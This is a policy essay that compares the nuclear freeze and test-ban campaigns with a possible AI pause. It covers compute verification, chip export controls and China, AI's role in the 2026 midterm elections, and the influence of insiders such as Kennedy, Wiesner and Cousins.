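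A campaign can make the same demand of two rival governments but put more pressure on one of them. A million people could march in New York, but the police harassed the small independent peace group that formed in Moscow that same year.

The best reply is that activists can reach a closed government without street protests. An American research group suggested the moratorium to Moscow, and an American environmental group put seismometers in Kazakhstan while the two governments were still arguing. Amramina and Pilipenko, looking back on the seismic project in *Советско-американский проект*, conclude that nongovernmental organizations can sometimes achieve what politicians cannot. But the Soviet Academy was a state body, and the project would not have gone ahead under a leader who opposed it.

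American government analysts explained the moratorium more cynically. FBIS Trends (1986) judged that Gorbachev's speech extending it seemed aimed mainly at Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. It also noted his unusual efforts to justify the extension to the Soviet public, which found such unilateral moves puzzling.

If that analysis was correct, Gorbachev was using Western opinion against Western governments, much as Ford describes, but he had to stop testing for a year and a half to do it. The protesters' influence in the West also seems to have given a dictatorship a reason for restraint, whereas Ford treats this kind of exploitation as a pure loss for the democracies.

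### What a rival could see of an AI pause

Some parts of an AI pause would be about as visible as missile silos, and others would be nearly invisible.

| What to check | Nuclear freeze | AI pause |
|---|---|---|
| Large sites | Silos and missile factories, visible from space | The biggest data centers, also visible from space |
| Essential input | Plutonium and enriched uranium, under established safeguards | Advanced chips, which sellers could register and track |
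| Forbidden activity | Missile flights and nuclear explosions, mostly detectable from a distance | Large training runs, which look from outside much like other heavy computing |
| Research | Component tests, of limited use without a flight test | Work on better algorithms, often useful immediately |
| Hidden copies | Each needs nuclear material and a workshop | A stolen model is a file that anyone with enough chips can run |

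Many proposals therefore focus on chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button." Governments would keep a global register of advanced chips, track each chip from factory to buyer, and make sellers check who their customers are. Manufacturers would also build limits into the chips, so that a large cluster could not exceed a set amount of computation or would need a renewed license to keep running.

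The paper's optimism is unsurprising, since Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI is a coauthor. But it acknowledges that some of these mechanisms, particularly the hardware changes, are not ready for use. Registers and customer checks mostly require laws and inspectors, but tamper-proof limits still have to be engineered, and chips already in use would not have them.

The paper mentions 10²⁰ operations per second as a possible threshold for scrutinizing a cluster and 10²⁵ total operations as an initial ceiling on training. A cluster at the first threshold would reach the training ceiling in about 28 hours at full speed, or roughly three days at a more realistic 40 percent. Monthly inspections could easily miss a training run that short, so monitoring would have to be continuous.

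A cluster one hundredth as large, about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, would take nine to ten months and could fit in an unremarkable building. Sanders and Casar's proposed pause sets its limit at the same 10²⁵ operations, so verifying a similar limit abroad would mean finding fairly small clusters. A limit of 10²⁷ would be much easier to police because anyone cheating would need a hundred times as many chips to finish in the same time. But better algorithms push regulators toward lower limits, where cheating is harder to spot.

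Limits on algorithms themselves probably can't be verified. The invisible guidance software in Heritage's argument was only one part of a missile, whereas an AI model is entirely software. A researcher can also carry a new training method across a border in her head. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, recounts the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security, and that key AI ideas would leak at a similar rate.

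Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, are skeptical for a different reason. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts from either side can check. AI researchers have no comparable way to establish in advance that a system will do harm, and attempts to read a model's internal workings are not yet conclusive enough to settle a dispute. They are writing about military AI, and they suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control.

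Their objection applies less to a pause than to the rules that would replace it, because a pause is easier to police while it lasts. An inspector verifying a pause needs to know only whether a large training run took place, which means checking chips and electricity use, but would have to judge the models themselves to verify that a country is building only safe ones.

Inspectors would also have to avoid learning the labs' secrets. The seismometers near Semipalatinsk recorded the size of an explosion without revealing the design of the warhead. An inspector who examines a lab's training code could take home the methods that give the lab its lead. Some of the proposed hardware might confirm how much computing a cluster had done without exposing the code, but this capability isn't ready.

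### China and the supply of chips

According to Hatz, critics of the nuclear analogy stress that AI is general-purpose, hard to detect and developed by private organizations. During a pause, data centers would still run existing models for hospitals and banks, so activity at a data center would not prove a violation.

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover most of the companies that can train AI models near the frontier, because almost all of them are American or Chinese. The number of companies, perhaps a dozen, may therefore matter less than it seems, even though just two governments held nearly all the warheads in 1982. The agreement would cover a smaller share of developers over time if training became cheaper.

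The analogy may be stronger on supply than its critics allow. Many countries mine uranium, and the Soviet Union had its own mines, reactors and missile factories, so Reagan could not have frozen the Soviet arsenal by withholding parts. For AI, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the finest ones. American companies lead in chip design. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, and Chinese labs have had to work with fewer and weaker chips, some smuggled and some rented abroad.

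An American government that wanted to slow down could therefore try to slow China too, without China's consent. Humans First, a conservative-led group that wants stronger AI guardrails, proposes export controls and visa restrictions in its "America First AI Policy" platform (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). These proposals are a shrewd way to reassure voters like those who stopped supporting the nuclear freeze when a pollster mentioned a Soviet advantage. But chip controls only slow China, and they give it a strong incentive to build a supply chain that nobody else can cut off.

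They could also make an agreement harder to reach. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that rivals cannot be expected to find a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead.

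A mutual AI pause now would leave China in second place. In 1982, American conservatives feared that a nuclear freeze would do that to the United States. Today, Chinese officials have more reason for that fear. This should make a mutual pause easier to sell to American voters than the nuclear freeze was, and harder to sell to Beijing. China might well ask for something in return, such as better access to chips, which would be unpopular in Washington.

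In 2023 China joined the United States and others in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organization for cooperation on AI. Neither the declaration nor the proposal called for a halt. The Soviet Union went much further in October 1983, when it submitted a proposal for a comprehensive nuclear freeze to the United Nations. The General Assembly adopted it in December by 84 votes to 19, with the United States voting against it. American critics called it propaganda, and perhaps it was, but freeze campaigners could at least demand that Reagan test whether the offer was sincere.

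Without an agreement, a country could still stop first and invite the other to follow, as Gorbachev did. He could wait 19 months because the Soviet Union's existing warheads deterred an attack just as well throughout. An American lead in AI could disappear more quickly. Chinese labs are some months behind, so a one-sided American pause of even a year might erase the whole lead. They would probably advance more slowly than they do now, because they learn a good deal from American models and would have fewer new ones to learn from. But an American president would have to be fairly confident of that before stopping first.

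## Public support, issue salience and votes

An American president with doubts about China might still accept a pause if refusing one seemed likely to lose votes. The nuclear freeze had large majorities in the polls and won almost every referendum, and White House officials feared it might hurt Reagan's chances of reelection. But Reagan won 49 states against a candidate who supported the freeze. Polls on regulating AI now show majorities of about the same size, and the midterm elections of November 2026 gave the first real indication of how much that support affects votes.

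### From opinion to votes

Public support threatens a politician only if voters give the issue some weight when they vote (political scientists call this salience), voters see a difference between the candidates on it, and the politician believes the issue will change votes. A voter who cares only about AI has no reason to switch between two candidates who agree about it. The politician's belief can matter more than the votes themselves, because a politician who expects to lose an election over an issue may change position before the vote.

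In a hypothetical district of 100,000 voters, 70,000 want a pause in AI development. Nearly all of them vote on the economy or out of party loyalty, and only 700 would switch to a candidate for supporting a pause. Another 5,000 voters oppose a pause so strongly that they would desert any candidate who supported it. Supporting a pause would therefore gain a candidate 700 votes and lose as many as 5,000. To offset a loss of 5,000, the candidate would need one in fourteen of the pause's supporters to vote on the issue.

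In 1982, people on both sides of the nuclear freeze debate had the example of the anti-abortion movement in mind. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reagan Administration Confronts the Freeze and a Rising Popular Consciousness* (1982), the freeze could become a kind of "nuclear right to life movement," and legislators who opposed it would lose votes.

Someone on the other side made a similar comparison in a memo in *Nuclear Freeze (6 of 16)*, a file kept by the White House aide Morton Blackwell and now held at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library. The writer credited anti-abortion voters with helping to defeat George McGovern, Birch Bayh and other liberal senators. The writer also suspected that the Catholic bishops wanted disarmament to count as "pro-life" so that Catholics would stop drifting toward conservative candidates. The memo predicted that the anti-abortion movement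 would not care. Catholics who agreed with the bishops about missiles could still choose candidates based on their position on abortion.

### The freeze on the ballot

According to Wittner, Forsberg and the activist George Sommaripa drew up a plan for the freeze campaign for 1980 to 1984. The campaign would win over peace groups, then major interest groups, then "Middle America," and only then enter electoral politics. But enthusiasts in western Massachusetts put the freeze on the ballot in November 1980, to the dismay of the movement's leaders. It won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it, and Lovely reports that 59 percent of voters favored it. The same districts voted for Reagan that day, so many people probably voted for both.

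Accounts of the 1982 freeze votes disagree about how many places took part. Wittner counts ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, with victories in nine of the states and all but three of the localities. Louis, in *Nuking the Freeze*, a Harvard Crimson column from just after the election, counted nine states and 21 cities. The state counts differ mainly because Wisconsin voted early, on September 14, which left nine states for election night in November. Arizona, one of those nine, rejected the freeze, so "nine states" can mean either the states that voted in November or the states that approved the freeze over the whole autumn. The local counts are harder to reconcile, though Louis left out counties and may have had incomplete returns.

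Wittner estimates that the measures covered about a third of the electorate, while Louis wrote that 25 percent of American voters took part. Wisconsin has only about 2 percent of the country's population, so it explains little of the gap. Many people who had the question on their ballot probably left it blank.

By either count the referendum was enormous, but it measured little besides support. Wisconsin's question asked whether the secretary of state should inform the president and Congress that the state's people wanted a mutual "moratorium and reduction, with appropriate verification." A yes vote bound nobody, and people could cast one without giving anything up, including a candidate they liked. The state's Republican governor, Lee Dreyfus, supported the measure. The local opposition was a new committee of veterans' leaders, professors, clergy and business people that charged $5 to join.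 In California, where Reagan spoke against the freeze, it passed by only about 52 percent to 48, far below its support in national polls.

The morning after the November votes, a CBS interviewer said that the freeze was not a top priority for voters. Louis was indignant and blamed the news media's ties to the arms industry. But the interviewer was probably right, and nothing in the results contradicts the remark. Unemployment had just passed 10 percent, and people can approve of a freeze by a wide margin while caring much more about their jobs.

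### The threat as the White House saw it

Reagan's officials took the freeze more seriously than CBS did. Robert McFarlane, deputy national security adviser in 1982, told Wittner in 1999 that they had seen it as a movement that could undermine support in Congress for new nuclear weapons, and as potentially "a serious partisan political threat" in the 1984 election. David Gergen, the White House communications director, recalled a widespread view that the freeze was "a dagger pointed at the heart" of the defense program.

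After Kennedy and Hatfield announced their resolution in March 1982, the administration organized what McFarlane called "a huge effort" against the freeze. He chaired a group of representatives from the CIA, the Defense and State departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the US Information Agency, and told them to travel the country with their deputies and publicly attack the freeze. This seems to have been the Nuclear Arms Control Information Policy Group, whose papers Santese studied. The administration denied that it was campaigning against the referendums, but in July Reagan told Californians that a freeze would leave the country "desperately vulnerable to nuclear blackmail."

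By the autumn he was attacking the campaigners as well. On November 11 he said that "foreign agents" had helped instigate the movement. When reporters pressed him, he cited two Reader's Digest articles and a report by the House Intelligence Committee. The committee's chairman replied that the FBI and CIA had no evidence of Soviet control, and a declassified FBI report confirmed this the following March.

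The White House records that Maar used support McFarlane's account, although he gave it 17 years later and former officials may exaggerate the dangers they survived.

The weapons budget was under threat as long as enough members of Congress feared that some voters would switch parties over the freeze, even if none did. It is harder to establish whether local support for the freeze moved individual House members. The Federation of American Scientists counted 122 of them in favor in April 1982, and 202 voted for the resolution in August. By then the campaign was active in three quarters of congressional districts, but no state had yet held a referendum on the freeze. The resolution gained 76 more votes by the following May, after the referendums, but the new Democratic members and the amendments may explain the gain just as well.

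The totals cannot show whether district support for the freeze changed legislators' votes, because the districts most enthusiastic about it also tended to elect liberals, who would have voted for it anyway. A convincing test would have to compare legislators of the same party and similar ideology whose districts differed in their support for the freeze.

### The test of 1984

In October 1983 the Democratic pollster Patrick Caddell called the freeze "the most significant citizens' movement of the last century." The Democrats put a nuclear freeze in their 1984 platform, and Walter Mondale ran on it. He carried only Minnesota and the District of Columbia.

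Average support for the freeze in 1983 polls was 72 percent, and Mondale won 41 percent of the vote. If support was still 72 percent among voters, and all of Mondale's voters favored the freeze, then 31 percent of voters favored it but chose Reagan, which is more than two fifths of the freeze's supporters. Some of Mondale's voters presumably opposed the freeze, so the share was higher.

A growing economy is the obvious explanation, but Reagan had also made the difference between the candidates on nuclear war harder to see. Since April 1982 he had been saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought," and he had told protesters against nuclear war, "I'm with you." Less than six weeks before the election, he met the Soviet foreign minister at the White House. A voter afraid of nuclear war could reasonably conclude that both candidates wanted to avoid one.

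The freeze movement may never have threatened Reagan's reelection, or it may have been a real threat that he removed by moving toward the voters. The size of his victory suggests that the freeze could not have made him lose the presidency. Nine in every hundred voters would have had to switch, and it seems unlikely that harsher rhetoric about the Soviets would have driven away that many when the economy was doing so well. But McFarlane and his colleagues could not have known this in 1982, when the country was in a deep recession and Reagan was unpopular, and they acted on a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

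This is fairly encouraging for campaigners, because it means a movement can influence officials without being able to defeat them. But the influence may not last beyond the election that reveals the movement's weakness. Wittner lists Reagan's victory, the Senate defeat and a rapid drop in news coverage after 1983 among the reasons the freeze campaign lost momentum and faded from public view later in the decade.

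### How much AI matters to voters

Support for regulating AI is at least as broad as support for the nuclear freeze was. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* (2026) cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70 percent of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy. In a Navigator Research poll that December, supporters of more regulation outnumbered opponents by 48 percentage points.

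Regulation is a much weaker demand than a pause. A poll that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 asked about something closer to a pause, and found that 64 percent of American adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for such a ban, and its figure combines people who want to wait with people who want to stop for good. Like the freeze polls, it does not show how many of them would change their vote over the issue.

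Estimates of AI's salience in 2026 range from less than half a percent of voters to 56 percent, depending on the question. In the table below, the New York Times/Siena and Reuters/Ipsos figures come from *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), and the NBC News poll comes from *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026). The result from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, comes from *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), and the exit poll comes from *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026).

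| Poll | Question | Result for AI or data centers |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, October 2026 | Most important issue in deciding their vote, in their own words | Under 0.5 percent, joint 19th |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | Most important problem facing the country | 3 percent |
| NBC News, October 2026 | Most important issue facing the country | 3 percent |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1 percent, the lowest of all the options |
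| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | How much of a factor it was in their vote | 56 percent called it crucial or major |

These results are compatible because voters can call several issues a major factor but name only one as the most important. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reported that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters but not the most crucial issue. Most Republicans in its exit polls did not want a data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans, much as people in western Massachusetts had supported both Reagan and the freeze.

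Hardly anyone in Cygnal's poll said AI had driven their vote. But when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

A small share of voters may be enough if they are determined. Hashim and colleagues point out that gun safety and abortion have never been top-five issues for most voters, but that their single-issue supporters can swing elections. In the Times/Siena poll of battleground states, AI ranked above both crime and gun policy. The argument is reasonable, but the 3 percent of voters who named AI as the country's biggest problem are not necessarily a bloc. Some were probably thinking of electricity bills and others of losing to China, and they would not all reward the same candidate.

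### Money and results in the 2026 midterms

Most of the AI money in the election came from rival networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. Its main funders were the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wanted stronger safeguards and received $40 million from Anthropic through its nonprofit arm. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, two newer groups led by Democrats, mostly attacked candidates they considered too friendly to the industry.

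As late as July, safety groups were far behind the industry in fundraising, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). By the election they had outspent it, $44.4 million to $27.9 million, according to Gage's figures. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's somewhat higher total of $79 million across 68 seats. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter and that Brockman pulled a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff.

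The biggest fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and safety groups spent $19 million supporting him, according to Fortune (2026). Stan's lower figure of about $15 million covers only Public First. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, whom neither side had backed. Lasher said on election night that he would not take direction from either company.

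Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a safety group, argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the industry's attacks had backfired and lifted Bores from single digits to within a few thousand votes of winning. The attacks may have helped him, but $19 million of spending in his support seems at least as good an explanation. The primary was also a poor test of whether AI policy affects how people vote, because Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, and voters who wanted strict rules for AI companies could have been satisfied with either man.

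Voters often had the same difficulty in November. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress from 1, for an AI skeptic, to 5, for an AI booster. On average, the two parties were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, so a voter worried about extinction would have learned little from the party label. The parties differed clearly only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

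| Group | Record in the general election, as Gage reports it |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lost all three competitive races it chose, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina; won safe seats and one Florida district |
| Public First | Four named Democrats won; four of five named Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | All six candidates it opposed lost |

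Party explains the safety side's apparent success better than AI does, because Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that night and won the Senate. Public First is the most informative case because it backed candidates in both parties. In July its nonprofit arm had announced $15 million for a dozen Republicans in Congress, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). If support for AI safety had been worth many votes, its Republicans should have done better than they did. In Florida's 25th district, Public First supported the Republican and Leading the Future supported the Democrat, and the Democrat won.

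The combined score of eleven out of eleven for Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together also counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten candidates were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans, which could explain their defeats. The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in Los Angeles, whose defeat is hard to attribute to a Democratic wave.

Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans it listed as defeated were AI boosters, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the Republicans in competitive seats were boosters to begin with. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by the super PAC Leading the Future had won their primaries, according to CNBC, but a super PAC can achieve that record by choosing candidates who are going to win anyway.

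Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concluded the morning after the election that AI "does not seem to have decided people's votes," except in certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, however, attributed the Democratic victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI. A Reason writer who likes data centers thought voters had punished Trump's party for his support of them.

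Reason also reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not, which counts against this view. Its explanation is that Republicans had turned against data centers too, which left Democrats less to attack. Democrats may also have used the issue most in their hardest races. Both explanations are plausible, but they only answer an objection to the idea of an AI election and don't provide evidence for it. Hashim's judgment seems the safest. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local measures, where they voted on that question alone, and there is little sign of a separate AI effect in races for Congress.

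Politicians nevertheless behaved as if AI could lose them votes. Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races, according to a Semafor analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Technology and AI ranked sixth among Democratic advertising topics, just behind foreign policy. Campaign operatives in both parties told the New York Post that attacks on data centers were performing poorly, and candidates had started to drop the subject shortly before the election.

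Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less than they did, and thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely as a result. Like the freeze's influence in 1982, this influence depends on what politicians believe about the next election. It could disappear in the same way if a few of them support strict rules in 2028 and lose.

Very little of the campaign concerned a pause. Public First's main backer was Anthropic, whose chief executive rejects a halt, so a win for a Public First candidate was not an endorsement of PauseAI. Leading the Future even spent $200,000 supporting a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. The clearest exception was Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, who called in October for a ban on superintelligent AI and described the issue as "the existential crisis of our time." He beat his Republican opponent, Mike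 Rogers. It was a very good year for Democrats, so his win does not show that calling for a ban gained him votes, but the call evidently did not lose him the election.

### Jobs, bills and children

Most voters who were angry about AI were worried about things other than extinction. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told Newsweek's post-election panel that people felt the world was spinning faster and slipping out of their control. Young union members in Michigan worried about the careers they were just starting. Reason argues that the main objection to data centers is the price of electricity. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat a senator she called "Data Center Darline," and her advertisements accused the senator of caring more about a data center than about the cost of living.

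The freeze campaign also drew on economic worries. The Central Park rally's theme was "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs," and campaigners in Wisconsin questioned the sanity of buying more warheads while millions were out of work. This combination worked because canceling a missile both slowed the arms race and saved money.

Some public complaints about AI fit the goal of slowing it down better than others. Labs could obey laws on electricity bills or children's chatbots without slowing down. Worries about these issues bring people to meetings and give politicians a reason to learn about AI, but they could also use up the time and goodwill available for AI laws. On the night he won his primary, Lasher listed children, jobs and the environment as what he would protect from AI companies.

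Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, think that Democrats will have to pass AI policies that change how voters feel in their daily lives by 2028. That standard is difficult for a pause to meet because the main benefit of a successful pause would be the absence of a disaster, which is harder for a senator to point to than a lower electricity bill.

Some people want to use the public's anger to push for broader regulation. Nick Penniman, the founder of the political reform group Issue One, told the same Newsweek panel that he understood the case for starting with children but thought "we need to go big," with a federal agency that could evaluate AI systems before release. The Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said that existing liability law might handle some specific harms but would be inadequate for existential risk. A pause campaigner could agree with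 both, though neither proposed a pause.

Jobs are probably the most promising common ground. A pause would delay models that could do work current ones cannot, though it would not reverse layoffs caused by existing models. People who fear unemployment and people who fear extinction could therefore want the same law. Politicians also have few alternatives to offer. When the moderator asked how policymakers should respond to workers' fears, Mamo suggested retraining and rules on AI-related layoffs, but conceded that such rules would be hard to enforce and that his side did not yet have a robust set of answers.

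## Allies inside government

After freeze campaigners won most of the 1982 referendums, they wrote to the White House asking for a meeting with Reagan. Kehler told WGBH that their delegation included at least one Catholic bishop and several scientists. The White House eventually replied with a one-paragraph form letter thanking them for supporting the president. Eight months earlier, Secretary of State Alexander Haig had attacked the freeze resolution the day after Edward Kennedy introduced it.

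Kennedy was what political scientists call an elite ally, an insider who advances a movement's aims from within institutions. Such people can do things that a crowd can't. A senator can put a proposal before Congress, and his staff can turn a slogan into a text that could pass. An adviser can answer a president's question in private or carry a message to a foreign leader. Any respected insider also makes it safer for cautious colleagues to agree. In the joint-effect model, such allies account for a large part of whatever protest achieves, so it matters where they come from and what the movement gives up for their help.

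### Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield

Hatfield's 1979 amendment never came to a vote, but Kehler learned of it through religious activists. According to *Christians Ended the Arms Race Once; Let’s Do It Again*, a Sojourners article by veterans of the movement, one of Hatfield's former aides had become managing editor of a Christian magazine, and the magazine's editor, Jim Wallis, told Kehler about the idea. People in the peace movement had helped to inspire the amendment, so the idea returned to activists with a Republican senator's sponsorship.

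Kennedy heard about the freeze from voters. A former aide to Representative Edward Markey recalls in WGBH's *Congress under the New Reagan Administration* that people in Massachusetts kept asking Kennedy about it, even though the economy was the main issue. According to Boston Magazine's *The Making of the Remaking of Edward M. Kennedy* (2009), he liked the general idea but wanted to test the arguments first, and found that arms control specialists had no good answer to the question "why not?" The Federation of American Scientists had already produced a substantively similar proposal in January 1982, so his staff did not have to write one from scratch.

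The timing also helped. The Congressional Research Service (1982) observed that the administration's delay in announcing its own arms control proposal had left an opening for freeze supporters. Kennedy used it to hold a press conference at American University, where his brother had called for a test ban in 1963. Averell Harriman, who had negotiated the test ban treaty, endorsed the freeze there. Within weeks, Kennedy and Hatfield published a book on the freeze. Kennedy also held his own hearing, because he sat on neither of the committees that dealt with arms. Markey's aide thinks the White House could have ignored the same resolution from almost anyone else, but not from Kennedy, because he seemed to be running for president.

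In return, the campaign lost control of its timetable, which was to build local support before going to Congress. Kehler and Forsberg spoke to Kennedy by phone just after their conference in Denver. They worried that they were "jumping ahead of our own strategy," but felt they could not turn down two senators. The House voted less than five months after Kennedy's press conference, before the campaign had built a real lobbying network.

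Henry Jackson, a Democrat, and John Warner, a Republican, sponsored a rival resolution to the freeze, which Reagan endorsed. Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control* reported that it had 61 sponsors in the Senate, about three times as many as Kennedy and Hatfield's resolution. Kehler remembers that ordinary Republicans and Democrats supported the freeze at similar rates, but that in Congress the Democrats seized hold of it and most Republicans shunned it.

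Kehler thinks the worse mistake came later, when the campaign broke the freeze into "bite-sized pieces" that Congress might accept. In his view, lobbyists have to work with the votes available, but a citizens' movement has to keep making its full demand.

Many activists later regretted going to Congress so early. Markey's aide disagrees, because a president can take back the agenda on foreign policy at any time. The aide is probably right. By 1984 Reagan had softened his language and reporters had lost interest, so a campaign that had waited would have missed its best moment. Better preparation might have won the very close vote of August 1982, but the resolution would still have been nonbinding, and Republicans controlled the Senate.

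### Jerome Wiesner and the women outside

Advisers can't force a vote, but they may see the president every day. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer from MIT, was President Kennedy's science adviser. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner, 1986*, he recalls that women marched around the White House every morning and that Kennedy would sometimes remark, "Your ladies are out there again." One rainy day Kennedy asked him where the fallout went. Wiesner said that rain usually washed it out of the air. "You mean it's coming down there?" Kennedy asked, looking out the window, and then rocked in his chair for a long time without speaking.

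Women Strike for Peace could draw President Kennedy's attention to fallout, but its members couldn't be in the room when he asked about it. Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, said that the group and SANE kept the health hazard in front of Kennedy daily. In 1970 Wiesner reportedly credited both groups, along with Linus Pauling, with moving Kennedy toward the test ban treaty. This is unusually direct testimony from an official, although Wiesner agreed with the women and had no reason to play down their influence.

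Wiesner also lost some important arguments. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, he told Kennedy that the United States did not have to follow, because none of the planned tests was essential for a new weapon. Kennedy resumed atmospheric tests in April 1962 anyway. Wiesner thought the decision was more political than technical, since the military, the weapons laboratories, Congress and the newspapers were pressing for tests. He and a colleague also wanted to build only about 400 long-range missiles, but Kennedy accepted his defense secretary's figure of 1,000. Protesters outside government and a sympathetic adviser inside it were not enough to prevent these decisions, even with a president who disliked nuclear weapons.

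### Norman Cousins as go-between

Cousins, the editor who helped start SANE, was useful as a messenger because he had no government post. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Norman Cousins, 1986* (1986), he explains that diplomats commit to fixed positions early because any concession can look like weakness, while private citizens can explore an idea without committing their governments.

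He already had some experience with unofficial diplomacy. In 1959 Eisenhower had asked him to help set up talks between private citizens of the two countries. In late 1962 he visited Khrushchev on behalf of Pope John XXIII and obtained the release of a Ukrainian archbishop. The following spring he visited Khrushchev again, at Khrushchev's Black Sea retreat, this time also carrying a message from Kennedy.

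The test ban talks had stalled over inspections on Soviet territory. Khrushchev had understood that the Americans would accept three a year, and had persuaded his colleagues to agree. Then he learned that the Americans wanted more, and concluded they were negotiating in bad faith. Cousins insisted for two days that it was a misunderstanding. He then packed his briefcase and said he would have to go home and confess he had failed. Khrushchev told him to sit down and agreed to start again.

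Wiesner says in his interview that most of the American advisers doubted they would ever carry out an inspection. They wanted the right to inspect mainly so that opponents at home couldn't claim the Russians were cheating. Five inspections a year would have been a reasonable compromise, but neither leader dared to offer it. Cousins could restore some trust between the two men, but he could do nothing about the senators and generals each of them feared. The treaty avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests.

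Historians differ somewhat on how much Cousins mattered. Wittner, in *Looking Back*, calls his role critical, while Pietrobon (2016), who used secret White House recordings, considers it important and overlooked but small. The smaller estimate seems safer, since Cousins thought the missile crisis had already made both leaders want agreements. A messenger probably helps most when both sides want a deal but distrust each other.

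Kennedy then gave Cousins a second job, coordinating a public campaign for ratification. Accounts of public opinion that summer conflict. Common Dreams (2013) reports an August poll in which 80 percent opposed the treaty, but Harris (1963), in *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*, had found majority support in July. Cousins remembered that letters to Congress ran 15 to 1 against a treaty before the campaign took hold and about even afterwards. The 80 percent figure may be a garbled version of that mail count. Either way, senators had reason to worry about the letters, because people who write to Congress care more about an issue than people who answer a pollster.

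The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The Council for a Livable World's *Nuclear Test Ban Anniversary* (2009) notes that the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, and most of his party's senators supported it. Kennedy needed Republican votes because ratification required 66 votes and only 55 Democrats voted yes.

Cousins gave up some of his independence in exchange for his access. SANE, which he had helped found, wanted an end to all testing, but he was now running the president's campaign for a partial ban. More than twenty years later, he still thought the partial ban was as far as the country could have gone at the time. Kennedy was less sure, according to Wiesner, who recalled that the president found so much enthusiasm on a speaking tour after the treaty that he came home thinking he would probably have fought harder for a complete ban had he known. Kennedy might have learned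 of that enthusiasm sooner if the campaign for a complete ban had been louder, although a louder campaign would not have changed the minds of the Joint Chiefs.

### Gorbachev's advisers

Some of the movement's most useful allies worked for the Soviet state. *Ideas do not float freely* (Risse-Kappen, 1994) examines how ideas from Western arms control circles reached the Soviet leadership in the 1980s. One was "common security," the view that neither superpower could be safe unless the other was safe too. West German Social Democrats developed it, and an international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme promoted it in a 1982 report. Georgy Arbatov, who headed the main Soviet institute for studying the United States, was a member of the commission. Western and Soviet scientists also knew each other from the Pugwash conferences, private meetings on nuclear dangers that began in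 1957.

These networks were active in the Soviet Union, West Germany and the United States, but their success varied. Risse-Kappen attributes much of the difference to domestic institutions, which determined whether outsiders could reach the people in power and whether they could then build a winning coalition. A few advisers could change Soviet policy by convincing one man. It was easier to get a hearing in Washington, but changing policy there also required support from Congress and the military.

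The Soviet experts had held many of their views for years, but Risse-Kappen notes that their expertise gained recognition only when Gorbachev took power and began to rely on them. Western scientists had therefore helped prepare ideas for a leader they had no part in choosing. If a hard-liner had succeeded Chernenko, the scientists' work might have had almost no effect.

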